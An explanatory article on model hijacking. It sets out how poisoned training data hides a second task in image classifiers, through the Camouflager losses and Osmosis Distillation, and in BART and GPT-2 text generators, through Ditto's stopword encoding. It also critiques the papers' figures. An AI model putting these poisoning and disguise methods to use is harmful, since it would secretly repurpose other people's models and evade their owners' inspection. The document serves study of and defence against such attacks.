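# Model hijacking: attacks that hide a second task in a neural network

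## What model hijacking is and how its success is measured

Model hijacking is an attack that makes another party's neural network do a second task its owner never intended, while the network still does the task it was trained for. For example, a company might put an image classifier online that gives each uploaded photograph one of ten labels, such as "bird", "ship" or "truck". If the classifier has been hijacked, a visitor can also use it to sort faces, by first running each portrait through a private program that redraws it to look like an ordinary picture of an animal or a vehicle. When the classifier returns "bird", the visitor looks up the label in a private table and finds that it means, say, "smiling, mouth open, no heavy makeup". The company's logs contain only the redrawn picture and its label, which look like ordinary use.

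The company is invented, but Salem, Backes and Zhang built the classifier and described it in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2022. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in those ten classes, and added disguised portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to the training images. They had sorted the portraits into eight groups by whether the person wears heavy makeup, has a slightly open mouth and smiles. The trained network correctly classified 85.9% of the objects in new photographs and 73.7% of new disguised faces. Recognising objects is the original task here, and sorting faces is the hidden task, which most papers call the hijacking task.

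### Classifiers, poisoned data and backdoors

A classifier takes an input, here the pixel values of an image, and gives back a probability for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its answer. To train one, the owner collects examples together with their correct labels. A loss function scores how far the network's answer on each example lies from the label, and an optimisation program adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, to bring the total down. In symbols, training looks for the weights

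Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

where F is the network, Θ its weights, xᵢ the i-th example, zᵢ its label and L the loss. The owner then checks the accuracy of the result, meaning the share of correct answers, on labelled examples that played no part in training.

The sum runs over every example in the training set, including any that an attacker has tampered with. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples so that training settles on weights that suit the attacker. CISPA's *How attackers can hijack machine learning models* (2022), a plain-language account from the research centre where Salem did this work, gives the simple example of a picture of an apple labelled "banana". Enough such examples make the classifier worse at recognising fruit, which its owner will probably notice. Some researchers, including Si, Backes and colleagues in *Two-in-One* (2023), reserve the term "data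 poisoning" for attacks that aim to do such damage. A wider sense, which covers the method whatever the attacker's aim, is more useful for discussing hijacking. Attackers can get bad examples into a training set when its owner pools data from many contributors, or they can publish them online and wait for the owner's web crawler to collect them.

A standard backdoor makes a network give one fixed wrong answer, but only when the input contains a trigger. Later papers treat *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as the first demonstration. It used a detector that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs as the trigger, and labelled the stop signs that carried it as speed limits. The resulting network's average accuracy on clean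 signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, but it classed 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. A test on clean photographs would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the square.

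The attack has the same effect as adding a separate detector for yellow squares that overrules the sign reader whenever it finds one. The attacker in this scenario cannot add a detector, since the user chooses the network's architecture. Instead, the poisoned examples lead training to one set of weights that performs both functions. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

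### The definition of 2022

Salem and colleagues replace the fixed answer used in BadNets with a whole task. They consider a model hijacked when an adversary can use it, after training, for a task that the adversary chose and that differs from the original. The attack should preserve the model's performance on the original task and go unnoticed by the owner.

In Salem and colleagues' threat model, the list of what the attacker knows and can do, the attacker can add examples to the training set. Once the model is in service, the attacker can send it inputs like any other user and see the top label. The attacker knows nothing about the network's architecture, weights or training procedure. Before the attack, the attacker must prepare examples of the hidden task, a hijackee dataset (samples that resemble the owner's data and serve as a pattern for the disguise), and a label mapping, the private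 table that pairs each answer of the hidden task with one of the owner's labels. The pairing can be arbitrary. Salem and colleagues always matched the first label with the first, the second with the second and so on. By their account, the hidden task cannot have more possible answers than the original task has labels, so a task that sorts faces into eight groups fits in a model with ten labels.

In the face experiment, "only the ability to poison the data" was a strong assumption. The attacker added 40,000 disguised portraits to 50,000 ordinary images, and so supplied 44% of the training data. Few companies would take nearly half their data from one unknown contributor. The attacker in *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) knows just as little about the victim's network and needs far fewer samples, only 50 synthetic images per class, but the victim downloads the whole fine-tuning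 set from the attacker.

Salem and colleagues set four requirements for a successful attack:

1. The hijacked model does the original task about as well as the model would have done without the attack, or better.
2. The attacker disguises the hidden-task samples so that they look like the owner's kind of data.
3. The hijacked model gives the right hidden-task answer for disguised samples.
4. For hidden-task samples without the disguise, the hijacked model's answers are random, or at least far less accurate than for disguised ones.

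The hidden task should fail on undisguised samples to keep the attack stealthy. If the owner or a curious user uploads a plain portrait, the answers should show no pattern that could reveal the task. When Salem and colleagues hid the recognition of handwritten digits in an object classifier, accuracy on plain digits was around 10%, which is what guessing achieves with ten digits. For plain faces it was under 20%. This requirement applies to attacks that disguise their inputs, so some later work omits it. Si and colleagues, who hide a text-classification task in models that translate or summarise, leave the inputs unchanged and list only the other three requirements.

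Model hijacking could cause two harms. The first is an accountability risk, since the model's owner may have to answer for an illegal or unethical service that runs on it, such as face recognition for pornographic films. The second is parasitic computing, in which the attacker runs an application on a model that someone else pays to operate.

### Utility

Utility is the hijacked model's performance on the original task, compared with that of a clean model trained without poisoned data. Salem and colleagues test both on the same clean images. In the face experiment, the clean model scored 89.7% and the hijacked one 85.9%. They call this loss of 3.8 points negligible, which understates the effect, because the owner's customers see over a third more mistakes, about fourteen per hundred objects instead of ten.

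Whether anyone would notice depends on what the owner can compare the model with. An owner who trains the model only once, on the poisoned data, has no clean version for comparison. Gu and colleagues describe a more careful user, who accepts a network only if its accuracy on private test data reaches a preset target. A loss of 3.8 points could make that user reject the network. Utility therefore measures stealth as much as quality. Hijacking can also raise utility. With digits as the hidden task, a CelebA face classifier improved from 80.4% to 81.6%, which Salem and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect of the extra data (more varied examples can keep a network from fitting its training set too closely).

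The definition of utility varies slightly between papers, and a utility figure is hard to interpret without the clean model's figure from the same experiment. Shi and colleagues report the hijacked model's plain test accuracy. For an object classifier with digits as the hidden task, one of their figures is 67.84%, far below the 85.9% cited above. But their attack works through dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, and their clean model was also trained on such a compressed set. In their main comparison, the two models' accuracies never differed by more than 1.52 points.

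### Attack success rate

Papers on backdoors and papers on hijacking both report an "attack success rate", and the two numbers are different things. Write f for the network's answer. For a standard backdoor, the rate is the share of test inputs x for which

f(x with trigger) = t

where t is the one label the attacker chose. For a hijacked model, it is the share of hidden-task test samples x, each with a true answer y, for which

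f(disguised x) = m(y)

where m is the label mapping. On the right-hand side of the backdoor formula stands a constant. In the hijacking formula it changes with y, so the network has to tell the samples apart, and the success rate is an ordinary accuracy on the hidden task.

A good score therefore means different things for a backdoor and a hidden task. A backdoored network that answered "speed limit" to every picture with a yellow square would score 100% without recognizing any signs. Few stop signs would be labeled as speed limits by accident. The detector without a backdoor classified 89.7% of clean stop signs correctly, so it could have mistaken at most 10.3% for speed limits, and a score of 90.3% is clearly due to the trigger. On a hidden task, a model that always gives the same answer scores only the share of samples in that class, and even a useless model gets some answers right.

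The success rate expected from guessing depends on the number of classes. Si and colleagues hijacked a translation model and report success rates of 84.63% on SST-2, where the task is to classify sentences as positive or negative, and 93.30% on AG News, where it is to sort news items into four topics. Random guessing would score 50% on SST-2 and 25% on AG News. The hijacked model therefore covered 69% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on SST-2 and 91% on AG News, a wider gap than the one between the raw success rates.

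Uniform random guessing is a fair baseline only when the classes are equally common. If 60% of the samples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class scores 60%. With eight equally common face groups, the baseline would be 12.5%, but Salem and colleagues describe the dataset as highly imbalanced and do not report the share of the largest group. The right baseline for their 73.7% is therefore somewhat higher than 12.5%, and the "under 20%" for plain faces may be no better than always guessing the largest group.

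There is a ceiling to consider too. A clean network that Salem and colleagues trained for the face task alone reached about 80.4%, so 73.7% is most of what anyone could have expected. Their experiments also allow a guess at where the rest went. When they poisoned the object classifier with faces in plain view, without any disguise, it sorted 80.0% of them correctly. Teaching one network two jobs cost almost nothing, then, and the disguise cost about six points. (One sentence in their results attaches the 80.0% and 73.7% to the reverse experiment, with objects as the hidden task; the conclusion and the other sections assign them to faces.)

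*CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds this comparison into its measures. The Exploitability Ratio is the hijacked model's accuracy on the hidden task divided by the accuracy of a clean model trained only on that task. The Camouflage Ratio is the equivalent for the original task. With traffic signs as the original task and house numbers as the hidden one, the paper reports an Exploitability Ratio of 94.21%. The clean model scored 95.52% on house numbers, so the hijacked model must have classified about 90% of them correctly. A clean ResNet-18 reached 99.22% on handwritten digits but only 61.57% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. A hidden-task accuracy of 60% would therefore be close to the clean model's on CIFAR-100 but poor on digits.

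The Exploitability Ratio adjusts for the accuracy a clean model reaches on the hidden task, but not for the accuracy of guessing. If the hidden task has two equally common answers and a clean model scores 90%, guessing alone would give a ratio of 56%.

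## Hiding a second task in an image classifier through poisoned data

An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training set has to express the hidden task in the owner's labels. The attack that Salem and colleagues built in 2022 therefore begins by mapping the hidden task's labels to the original task's labels. Suppose the original task is CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are, in order, airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The hidden task is to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images. Matching the labels in order turns 0 into "airplane", 1 into "automobile", and so on. The attacker uses this mapping to label the poisoned examples and later to translate the model's predictions back into digits.

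The easiest way to teach a classifier this table is to add the digits to the training set unaltered, under their new labels. Salem and colleagues call this the naive attack. After training, the "cat" output responds to both cats and 3s. Digits look so unlike photographs of animals and vehicles that the two tasks hardly interfere with each other. The classifier correctly classified 99.5% of new digits and 89.2% of objects, against 89.7% of objects for a clean model. But any owner who opens the training folder will find thousands of handwritten digits, so the naive attack serves mainly as a baseline for how well the second task can perform when the attacker doesn't disguise the data.

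The full attack also disguises the images that the attacker adds. The attacker uses a private program to merge a handwritten 3 with a photograph of a truck. The resulting picture looks like the truck but still has, for a neural network, the features of the 3. The attacker adds it to the training set with the label "cat", along with another 3 disguised as a frog, also labeled "cat", and a 7 disguised as the same truck, labeled "horse". The owner then trains the network on the whole set. To match all these labels, the network has to answer "truck" for an ordinary truck, "cat" for a truck with the features of a 3, and "horse" for a truck with the features of a 7.

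Once the classifier is in service, the attacker can use it to read new digits. The private program merges a new 3 with, for example, a photograph of a ship, and the attacker uploads the result. The classifier labels it "cat", and the table converts "cat" back to 3. The classifier still labels an ordinary photograph of the same ship "ship". The disguise works somewhat like a trigger, in that the hidden task runs only on pictures that carry it.

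The attacker has to run the private program for every query, which reduces the benefit of parasitic computing. Salem and colleagues put the price of hosting a model with Google in Europe at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour. A hijacker avoids that charge but still needs their own machine to disguise the queries. For a task as easy as reading digits, that machine could run a digit classifier instead.

### The Camouflager

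The private program is a neural network that Salem and colleagues call the Camouflager. It has two encoders, which turn images into internal codes, and one decoder, which turns a code back into an image. One encoder takes a picture x_o from the hijackee dataset (the truck) and the other takes a hidden-task sample x_h (the 3). The program joins the two codes end to end, and the decoder produces the camouflaged sample x_c:

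x_c = D[E_o(x_o), E_h(x_h)]

Each encoder has four convolutional layers, and the decoder has four that run the other way. The attacker trains all three parts together, and the loss function determines what kind of picture comes out. Its first component is the visual loss,

‖x_c − x_o‖

where the bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers, in this case pixel values. The visual loss is zero if the output is an exact copy of the truck, so it pulls the output towards the truck's appearance.

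The semantic loss compares features instead of pixels:

‖φ(x_c) − φ(x_h)‖

Here φ is a feature extractor, a ready-made classifier used without its final layer. Salem and colleagues used MobileNetV2 and took the values in its second-to-last layer. These values represent features that help tell classes apart, and the semantic loss pulls the output's features towards those of the 3. The attacker cannot see the victim's network, so the attack relies on different image classifiers learning similar features.

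The Chameleon attack, the simpler of the two versions, trains the Camouflager to minimise the sum of both losses:

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖φ(x_c) − φ(x_h)‖

Copying the truck exactly would bring the first term to zero but leave the second large, and copying the 3 exactly would do the reverse. Training is meant to produce pictures that keep both terms low. Such pictures exist because many small changes to pixels, each hardly visible, can together change a network's features a lot.

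In each round of training, the attacker randomly re-pairs the hijackee pictures with the hidden-task samples, so that the Camouflager learns to disguise any digit as any object. The experiments used 10,000 digits for this step. Neither loss depends on the victim's network, so one Camouflager can be used against several victims. Salem and colleagues reused their CIFAR-10 Camouflagers on a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and the hidden task worked at least as well, at 99.5% for digits and 76.3% for faces.

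The Adverse Chameleon attack is for cases where the hidden task's images resemble the owner's. It adds a third component, the adverse semantic loss, which rewards the Camouflager for moving the output's features away from those of the hijackee picture. Because the attacker wants this distance to be large, it enters with a minus sign:

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖φ(x_c) − φ(x_h)‖ − ‖φ(x_c) − φ(x_o)‖

For example, suppose a single feature has a value of 2 for the truck and 5 for the digit 3. The Chameleon objective measures the disguised picture's distance from 5, so moving the feature from 3 to 4 lowers the loss from 2 to 1. The Adverse Chameleon objective also subtracts the distance from the truck's 2, so the same move lowers the loss from 2 − 1 = 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, which is twice the reduction. Past 5, the Chameleon loss rises again, while the Adverse Chameleon loss stays at −3. In effect, the extra term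 doubles the weight of features relative to appearance, and the disguised picture no longer has to match the digit, only to differ from the truck at least as much as the digit does.

### What the experiments measured

Salem and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, as the victim's classifier. They enlarged all images to 224 by 224 pixels and copied the grey values of the digits into three colour channels. They used the CelebA faces, divided into eight groups, as well as digits and objects. In most experiments the attacker made 40,000 camouflaged samples.

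| Hidden task | Original task | Attack | Utility (clean model) | Success rate (undisguised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Objects | Chameleon | 89.2% (89.7%) | 99% (99.5%) |
| Digits | Faces | Chameleon | 81.6% (80.4%) | 99.5% (99.7%) |
| Faces | Objects | Chameleon | not given | 65.7% (80.0%) |
| Faces | Objects | Adverse Chameleon | 85.9% (89.7%) | 73.7% (80.0%) |
| Objects | Faces | Adverse Chameleon | 84.2% (80.4%) | 56.8% or 58.6% (86.8%) |

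Digits are close to a best case for the attack. Disguising them lowers accuracy on the hidden task by at most half a point, and accuracy on the original task falls by half a point or rises slightly. Faces are harder to hide among objects. Salem and colleagues say this is because a face contains more information than a grey digit, and because photographs of faces resemble photographs of objects more than digits do, so the features of the hijackee picture interfere. With the plain Chameleon loss, disguising the faces lowered accuracy on the hidden task by 14.3 points, and adding the adverse term recovered eight of them.

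The last row of the table contains two values because the paper contradicts itself. The introduction gives 58.6% for objects hidden in a face classifier, but the results section gives 56.8%, probably because someone swapped two digits. The results section also mixes up the datasets for this figure, attributing it to faces hidden in an object classifier. The same paragraph says utility was 2.6 points higher than with the naive attack. Only the face classifier had such a gain, so the table follows the introduction's assignment. Both contradictions remain in the version published by the symposium.

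Whichever figure is right, the disguise lowered the score by about 30 points here, compared with only six when faces were hidden among objects. Hiding a busy photograph behind a portrait seems much harder than the reverse, although the paper does not discuss the difference.

Salem and colleagues varied several parts of the set-up to see what the attack depends on. The attack also worked on two other classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG16, both starting from pretrained weights. The success rate stayed above 99% for digits and above 70% for faces, and utility stayed within a point of the clean model's. The choice of feature extractor mattered more. Replacing MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, a faster network, lowered the success rate from 99% to 80.7% for digits and from 73.7% to 60.5% for faces. Measuring the losses by straight-line (L2) distance left the success rate at 99.5% for digits but lowered it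 to 63.2% for faces. For a task as hard as sorting faces, the attacker therefore needs a well-chosen set-up but cannot test it on the victim's network beforehand.

The size of the hijackee dataset had a less consistent effect. With faces hidden among objects, the success rate was 44.7% with 10 hijackee pictures, 60.5% with 100, 73.7% with 1,000 and 65.8% with 10,000. There is no obvious reason for the drop at 10,000. Chance differences between training runs could explain it, but Salem and colleagues report only one figure per setting, without any measure of spread. The drop is 7.9 points, about as large as the 8.0-point difference between Adverse Chameleon and Chameleon. Because that difference was also measured on only one pair of datasets, the evidence that the adverse term helps is weak.

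An independent check would help, but the original code has been hard to get. The paper links to AhmedSalem2's GitHub repository *Model-Hijacking*, which in May 2024 contained only a promise to release the code soon. He et al. had to rebuild both attacks from the description to compare them with their own method. They used ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 as in the original, with 20,000 disguised images, and chose two collections of digits, MNIST and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs).

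With MNIST as the original task and house numbers as the hidden one, both attacks failed. Their Exploitability Ratio was below 10%, so the hijacked models must have correctly classified fewer than one house number in ten, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The attacks worked better when handwritten digits were hidden behind pictures of house numbers, probably because a street photograph has much more texture in which to hide another image than a handwritten digit on a plain black background. Salem and colleagues never used MNIST pictures as the disguise, so the result does not contradict theirs. However, it comes from researchers presenting a competing attack, which scored above 94% in both directions, and they had little reason to spend long tuning the older ones.

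### The price in training data

In the main experiments, which used an object classifier, the attacker's share of the training data was 44%. It rose to half when the original task was sorting faces, because the owner's face dataset contained only 40,000 images.

For digits, Salem and colleagues got the same 99% success rate with 10,000 camouflaged samples, 17% of the training set, as with 40,000. They tried nothing smaller, so the minimum could be well below 17%. For faces, however, cutting the camouflaged samples from 40,000 to 20,000 (from 44% to about 28% of the data) lowered the success rate from 73.7% to 63.2%. Utility rose slightly, from 85.9% to 86.7%.

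A hidden task takes more examples to teach than a backdoor because it is a whole classification problem rather than a single rule. This weakens the broad claim by Salem and colleagues, in their threat model, that the attack applies wherever data poisoning does. They give the example of federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, each with their own data. If a hundred participants hold equal amounts of data, an attacker would need to control 17 of them to match the smallest share of poisoned data in the experiments, since each holds only 1%. The attack is more plausible when a model's owner buys or downloads a large part of the training set from a single supplier.

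### How well the disguise hides the samples

Salem and colleagues measured the disguise by averaging the distance from each of 1,000 camouflaged samples to its closest original image. For digits disguised as CIFAR-10 objects, the average was 0.51, against 0.93 for undisguised digits. The paper calls this "about 82% less", but the reduction is 45%. The 82% is how much larger 0.93 is than 0.51. The paper makes the same mistake for digits disguised as faces, where the distance fell from 1.2 to 0.77, a reduction of 36% rather than the reported 56%. Even with these corrections, the disguise moves the samples a good part of the way towards the owner's data.

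Even the corrected figures are hard to interpret, because Salem and colleagues do not report how far an ordinary CIFAR-10 image lies from its own nearest neighbour. The camouflaged samples would blend in if that distance were 0.5, but stand out if it were 0.1. As a second test, the researchers use t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The camouflaged samples lie among the originals on these maps, while undisguised ones lie apart. Each map shows only 100 samples of each kind, and none of the tests involved people. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the camouflaged images have visible, unnatural artefacts. They suggest giving more weight to the visual loss or adding a second network that penalises unnatural images, but leave both for later work.

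The labels are a bigger giveaway than the artefacts. A 3 disguised as a truck is labelled "cat" in the training set, so anyone who looks at it sees a mislabelled truck. With random pairs and ten labels, the label fits the picture only about one time in ten, so some 36,000 of the 40,000 camouflaged samples would look mislabelled, in a training set of 90,000. A better disguise makes the wrong label more obvious. Once the classifier is in use, its logs also fill up with trucks and ships apparently misclassified as cats. The distances and the maps don't detect this because they compare pictures and ignore labels. The two defences in the paper, denoising the images and filtering answers by entropy (how uncertain the classifier is), don't check for it either.

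Repeated photographs are another clue. The hijackee dataset in the main experiments contained 1,000 photographs, or possibly 1,000 from each of eight classes (the wording is ambiguous). The attacker made 40,000 camouflaged samples from them, using each photograph 40 times on average, or five times if there were 8,000. An owner who searched for near-duplicates, a routine step in cleaning a dataset, could find groups of almost identical trucks under several different labels.

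All this applies to an owner who inspects the data. Large training sets often contain wrong labels and duplicates, and an owner who never inspects them would miss 36,000 odd examples as easily as 360. But the stealth requirement in the definition of model hijacking concerns owners who do inspect their data, and the 2022 experiments are weaker evidence of stealth than their success rates suggest.

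### More hidden classes than labels

The hidden task can have no more classes than the original task because the attacker needs a separate label to decode each hidden class. If the digits 3 and 8 both map to "cat", an attacker who receives "cat" cannot tell which digit was in the image.

Two of the paper's experiments appear to break this rule. Salem and colleagues hide ten digits in a face classifier that has only eight labels, and in another experiment they hide ten kinds of object in it. With eight labels for ten equally common digits, at least two digits have no label of their own, so even a perfect attack would score no more than 80%. The reported success rate is 99.5%, and the naive attack with objects also exceeds the limit, at 86.8%. The most likely explanations, neither of which the paper mentions, are that the experimenters left out two classes of the hidden task or that they gave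 the face classifier two spare outputs, which a real owner would have no reason to do.

For hidden tasks with more classes, Salem and colleagues propose using two queries. For example, an attacker might want a classifier with ten labels to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet, numbered from 0 for A to 25 for Z. The attacker divides the letters into three clusters, A to J, K to T and U to Z, and assigns each cluster a small coloured square. The attacker then adds each disguised letter to the training set in two forms. The label stands for the cluster when the image has no square, and for the remainder after dividing the letter's number by ten when the cluster's square is in the corner.

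To read an M, which has the number 12, the attacker first sends the disguised letter without a square. The classifier outputs "automobile", the second label, which stands for the second cluster, K to T. The attacker then adds that cluster's square to the picture and sends it again. This time the classifier outputs "bird", the label for remainder 2, and M is the only letter from K to T with that remainder. Two outputs, each with ten possible labels, can in principle distinguish a hundred classes.

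The scheme did badly in practice. With digits hidden in an object classifier, utility hardly changed, but the success rate fell below 30%. Some loss is expected because both queries must be answered correctly, but if each answer had been right 99% of the time, as in the simple attack, the pair would still have succeeded in 98% of cases. If the two steps were equally reliable and independent, a combined rate below 30% means each was right less than 55% of the time. The network evidently failed to learn the two overlapping sets of labels, even though there were only ten digits, which would have fitted into the ten labels without any clusters. The scheme is also less stealthy, because the second query of each pair carries one of a few fixed coloured squares.

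He et al. remove the limit by attaching a private extra layer to the classifier's outputs. This requires the attacker to control the training and see the full list of scores. No one has found a comparable method for attackers who can only poison data.

### Osmosis Distillation

The most recent attack on image classifiers, *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi and colleagues, March 2026), aims instead to reduce the amount of data needed. It uses 50 images per class, or only 500 for a ten-class problem. It targets people who fine-tune a pretrained network, training it a little further for their own purpose, and who use a distilled dataset to save time. The attacker publishes such a dataset and waits for someone to train on it.

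The attack has an osmosis stage and a distillation stage. Osmosis is a close relative of the Chameleon attack. A network called the Transporter, again with two encoders and a decoder, merges an ordinary picture with a hidden-task sample. Its loss is the Chameleon sum with adjustable weights,

λ_v ‖x_c − x_o‖ + λ_s ‖φ(x_c) − φ(x_h)‖

so that the attacker can trade appearance against hidden features by changing λ_v and λ_s. The Transporter also has a different architecture, the U-Net, a common design for networks that turn one image into another.

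Distillation then compresses the merged pictures in four steps:

1. The attacker cuts each picture into patches of equal size and scores them for realism. A patch scores well if a pretrained classifier, given only that patch, still predicts the right label. The formula also includes a "human observer", but no person looks at the patches. The label that human annotators once gave to the picture stands in for one.
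2. The best patches of a class are joined, four at a time, into new pictures of the normal size.
3. Each new picture gets a soft label, a set of probabilities over all the classes in place of a single answer.
4. The attacker adjusts the new pictures until training on them changes a network's weights in nearly the same way as training on the full set of merged pictures.

The last step is called trajectory matching. The attacker first trains a network on the full set and records its weights θ* along the way. A second network starts from the recorded weights at step t and trains for i steps on the small set, which gives the weights θ̂. The loss is

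‖θ̂_{t+i} − θ*_{t+g}‖² / ‖θ*_t − θ*_{t+g}‖²

The numerator is the squared distance between the point the second network reaches by training on the small set and the point the full set had led to after g steps. The denominator is the distance the recorded run covered in those g steps. A value of 0 means the small set reproduces the effect of the full set exactly, and a value of 1 means the second network is no closer to the goal than when it started. Much of the attack's success depends on trajectory matching. When Shi and colleagues left it out, the success rate for digits hidden in an object classifier fell clearly, while utility stayed about the same.

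The number of patches also matters. Pictures made from a single patch gave low utility and a low success rate, and four patches gave the best results on both. With more than four, both fell, and with 25 the classifier was close to useless. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each of those 25 patches is only about 44 pixels wide, too small to show much.

At 50 images per class, success rates were above 96% for all hidden tasks with ten classes and above 64% for those with a hundred. With half as many images, utility declined, but the success rate for ten classes was still above 84%. The attacker does not need to know which network the victim will fine-tune. Shi and colleagues used ResNet-18 to prepare a dataset with objects as the original task and digits as the hidden one, and three other networks trained on it correctly classified between 95.5% and 97.9% of the digits. The attack also works on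 larger photographs. When Shi and colleagues drew 200 classes from the ImageNet photo collection, using half for the original task and half for the hidden one, success rates were roughly 60% to 70%, depending on the victim's network and the feature extractor.

Shi and colleagues describe this as hijacking "with the fewest samples", which is true of the number of images but not of their share of the training data. The attacker supplies 100% of the victim's distilled training set, compared with 17% to 44% of the data in the 2022 experiments with an object classifier. The attacker also chooses the ordinary pictures and the labels, and can adjust everything together before the victim sees any of it. The attack depends on a victim who trusts one supplier completely, and it provides little evidence of how many bad samples would be enough if the owner had collected most of the training set independently.

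Models trained on distilled data reach only about 64% to 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with or without a hidden task. This also limits the possible victims to people who would deploy such a model because they care more about quick training than about accuracy.

An owner can improve the model by mixing real photographs into the distilled data. Shi and colleagues tested how this affects the hidden task by raising the proportion of real data from 1% to 90%. Up to 50%, neither utility nor the attack's success rate changed much. Beyond 70%, utility improved markedly and the success rate dropped sharply. They consider the attack robust because people who use distilled data usually add only a small amount of real data.

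It probably takes little more than a thousand real photographs to weaken the attack on a ten-class model, about 2% of what CIFAR-10 provides for training, and adding them also gives the owner a better classifier. This estimate assumes that the 70% refers to the share of real images in the mixture, which means adding about 1,170 real images to the 500 distilled ones. The paper could also mean 70% of the original collection, which for CIFAR-10 would be 35,000 photographs. That reading is hard to reconcile with the results, because Shi and colleagues saw almost no change in accuracy at 50%, and 25,000 real photographs should have raised an accuracy of 68% considerably.

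## Hiding the answer in generated text and crossing between kinds of data

The attacks on image classifiers depend on many small changes to pixels, but any change to a sentence replaces, adds or removes a whole word, which a reader may well notice. Text generators also lack the fixed list of labels that the attacker's private table relies on. A translation program, for example, produces a different sentence for nearly every input.

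Generators give the attacker some freedom because they rarely have a single correct output. An English sentence usually has several acceptable German translations, and the attacker can hide an answer in the choice among them. Si and colleagues used this idea in an attack called Ditto. It leaves the input unchanged and disguises the answer in the output, whereas the 2022 attack on image classifiers disguised the input.

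### How Ditto puts a label into a sentence

Suppose a company is training an English–German translator, and an attacker wants it to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. The attacker prepares the poisoned data in four steps:

1. The attacker runs each review through a public model that does the same job as the victim's, such as Google Translate, and gets a normal translation.
2. The attacker divides the most common German function words, known as stopwords (the equivalents of "the", "but" or "which"), into two sets. One set stands for "positive" and the other for "negative". Si and colleagues used a list of 232 stopwords, so each set had 116.
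3. A program works words from the right set into each translation.
4. The attacker publishes the reviews, unaltered, together with the doctored translations, and waits for the company to collect them as training data.

The program in step 3 relies on a masked language model, a network that fills gaps in sentences. Si and colleagues used a German version of BERT, a well-known model of this type. The program goes through the translation position by position, either blanking out the word there or opening a new gap, and collects the model's most probable fillers. It then scores every resulting sentence y:

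S(y) = sim(y, y₀) + n(y) / |y|

Here y₀ is the normal translation, and sim is the cosine similarity between the two sentences' numerical representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The second term is the number of words from the right set, n(y), divided by the length of the sentence. The sentence with the highest score goes into the next round. Si and colleagues ran five rounds for film reviews and ten for tweets and news items.

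The formula limits how much meaning a word replacement can lose, and the limit is stricter in longer sentences. In a ten-word sentence, replacing a word with one from the right set adds 0.1 to the second term, so the program accepts the change if similarity falls by less than 0.1. In a 38-word sentence, the same change adds 0.026, so similarity must fall by less than that. Consistent with this, the doctored translations of longer texts were more similar to the normal ones. Similarity was 0.544 for film reviews, which averaged 9.4 words, 0.738 for tweets, with 19 words, and 0.936 for news items, with 38 words.

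### Decoding the answer

Once the translator is in service, the attacker sends it a new review and counts the stopwords in the translation. Si and colleagues thought that a rare word should count for more than a common one, so they gave each stopword v a weight:

F(v) = 1 − c(v) / N

where c(v) is how often the word occurs in the normal translations and N is the total number of stopwords in them. The score of a label is the sum of the weights of all output words in its set, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

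In this invented English example, a hijacked summariser replaces the translator. The attacker submits a film review and gets back "The film follows an old sailor who then returns to port on crutches." The sentence contains six stopwords.

| Word | Set | Share of all stopwords | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | negative | 12% | 0.88 |
| an | positive | 1% | 0.99 |
| who | negative | 1% | 0.99 |
| then | positive | 1% | 0.99 |
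| to | negative | 6% | 0.94 |
| on | positive | 3% | 0.97 |

The sentence contains three words from each set, so counting them gives a tie. The weights add up to 2.95 for "positive" and 2.81 for "negative", so the attacker reads the review as positive.

The weights can do little more than break ties. The shares of the 232 words add up to one, so the average weight is 1 − 1/232, or 0.996. A word would need to make up half of all stopwords to count half as much as a rare one. In a sentence of normal length, the set with more words will almost always score higher, even if it has only one more than the other.

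Once the victim has trained the model, a Ditto attacker needs only a program that counts words to decode its output, whereas the image attack needs a private neural network. Si and colleagues cite a price of $5 per thousand text records for predictions from a hosted model, and the owner would pay this instead of the hijacker. As an example of harm to the owner's reputation, they imagine someone hijacking a public translator to grade toxic messages and running a contest on it.

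### What the hijacked generators achieved

Si and colleagues attacked three kinds of text generator. They made a translator and a summariser by fine-tuning the smaller version of BART, a pretrained text model. They used WMT16, a collection of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, for the translator and 287,113 news articles with summaries for the summariser. For the third generator, they fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which continues a text from its opening words, on news articles.

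The hidden tasks included SST-2 (the film reviews from the example), AG News (news topics), IMDB (much longer reviews with the same two answers as SST-2), TweetEval (tweets sorted into positive, neutral and negative) and QNLI (deciding whether a passage answers a question). Si and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate BART model on each hidden task alone and used its score as a ceiling. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between guessing and that ceiling the hijacked model closed, assuming equally common classes.

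| Original task | Hidden task | Success rate | Guessing | Ceiling | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | SST-2 | 84.63% | 50% | 94.38% | 78% |
| Translation | TweetEval | 55.34% | 33% | 69.14% | 61% |
| Translation | AG News | 93.30% | 25% | 95.10% | 97% |
| Translation | QNLI | 82.26% | 50% | 92.00% | 77% |
| Summarisation | SST-2 | 89.68% | 50% | 94.38% | 89% |
| Summarisation | IMDB | 92.66% | 50% | 95.49% | 94% |
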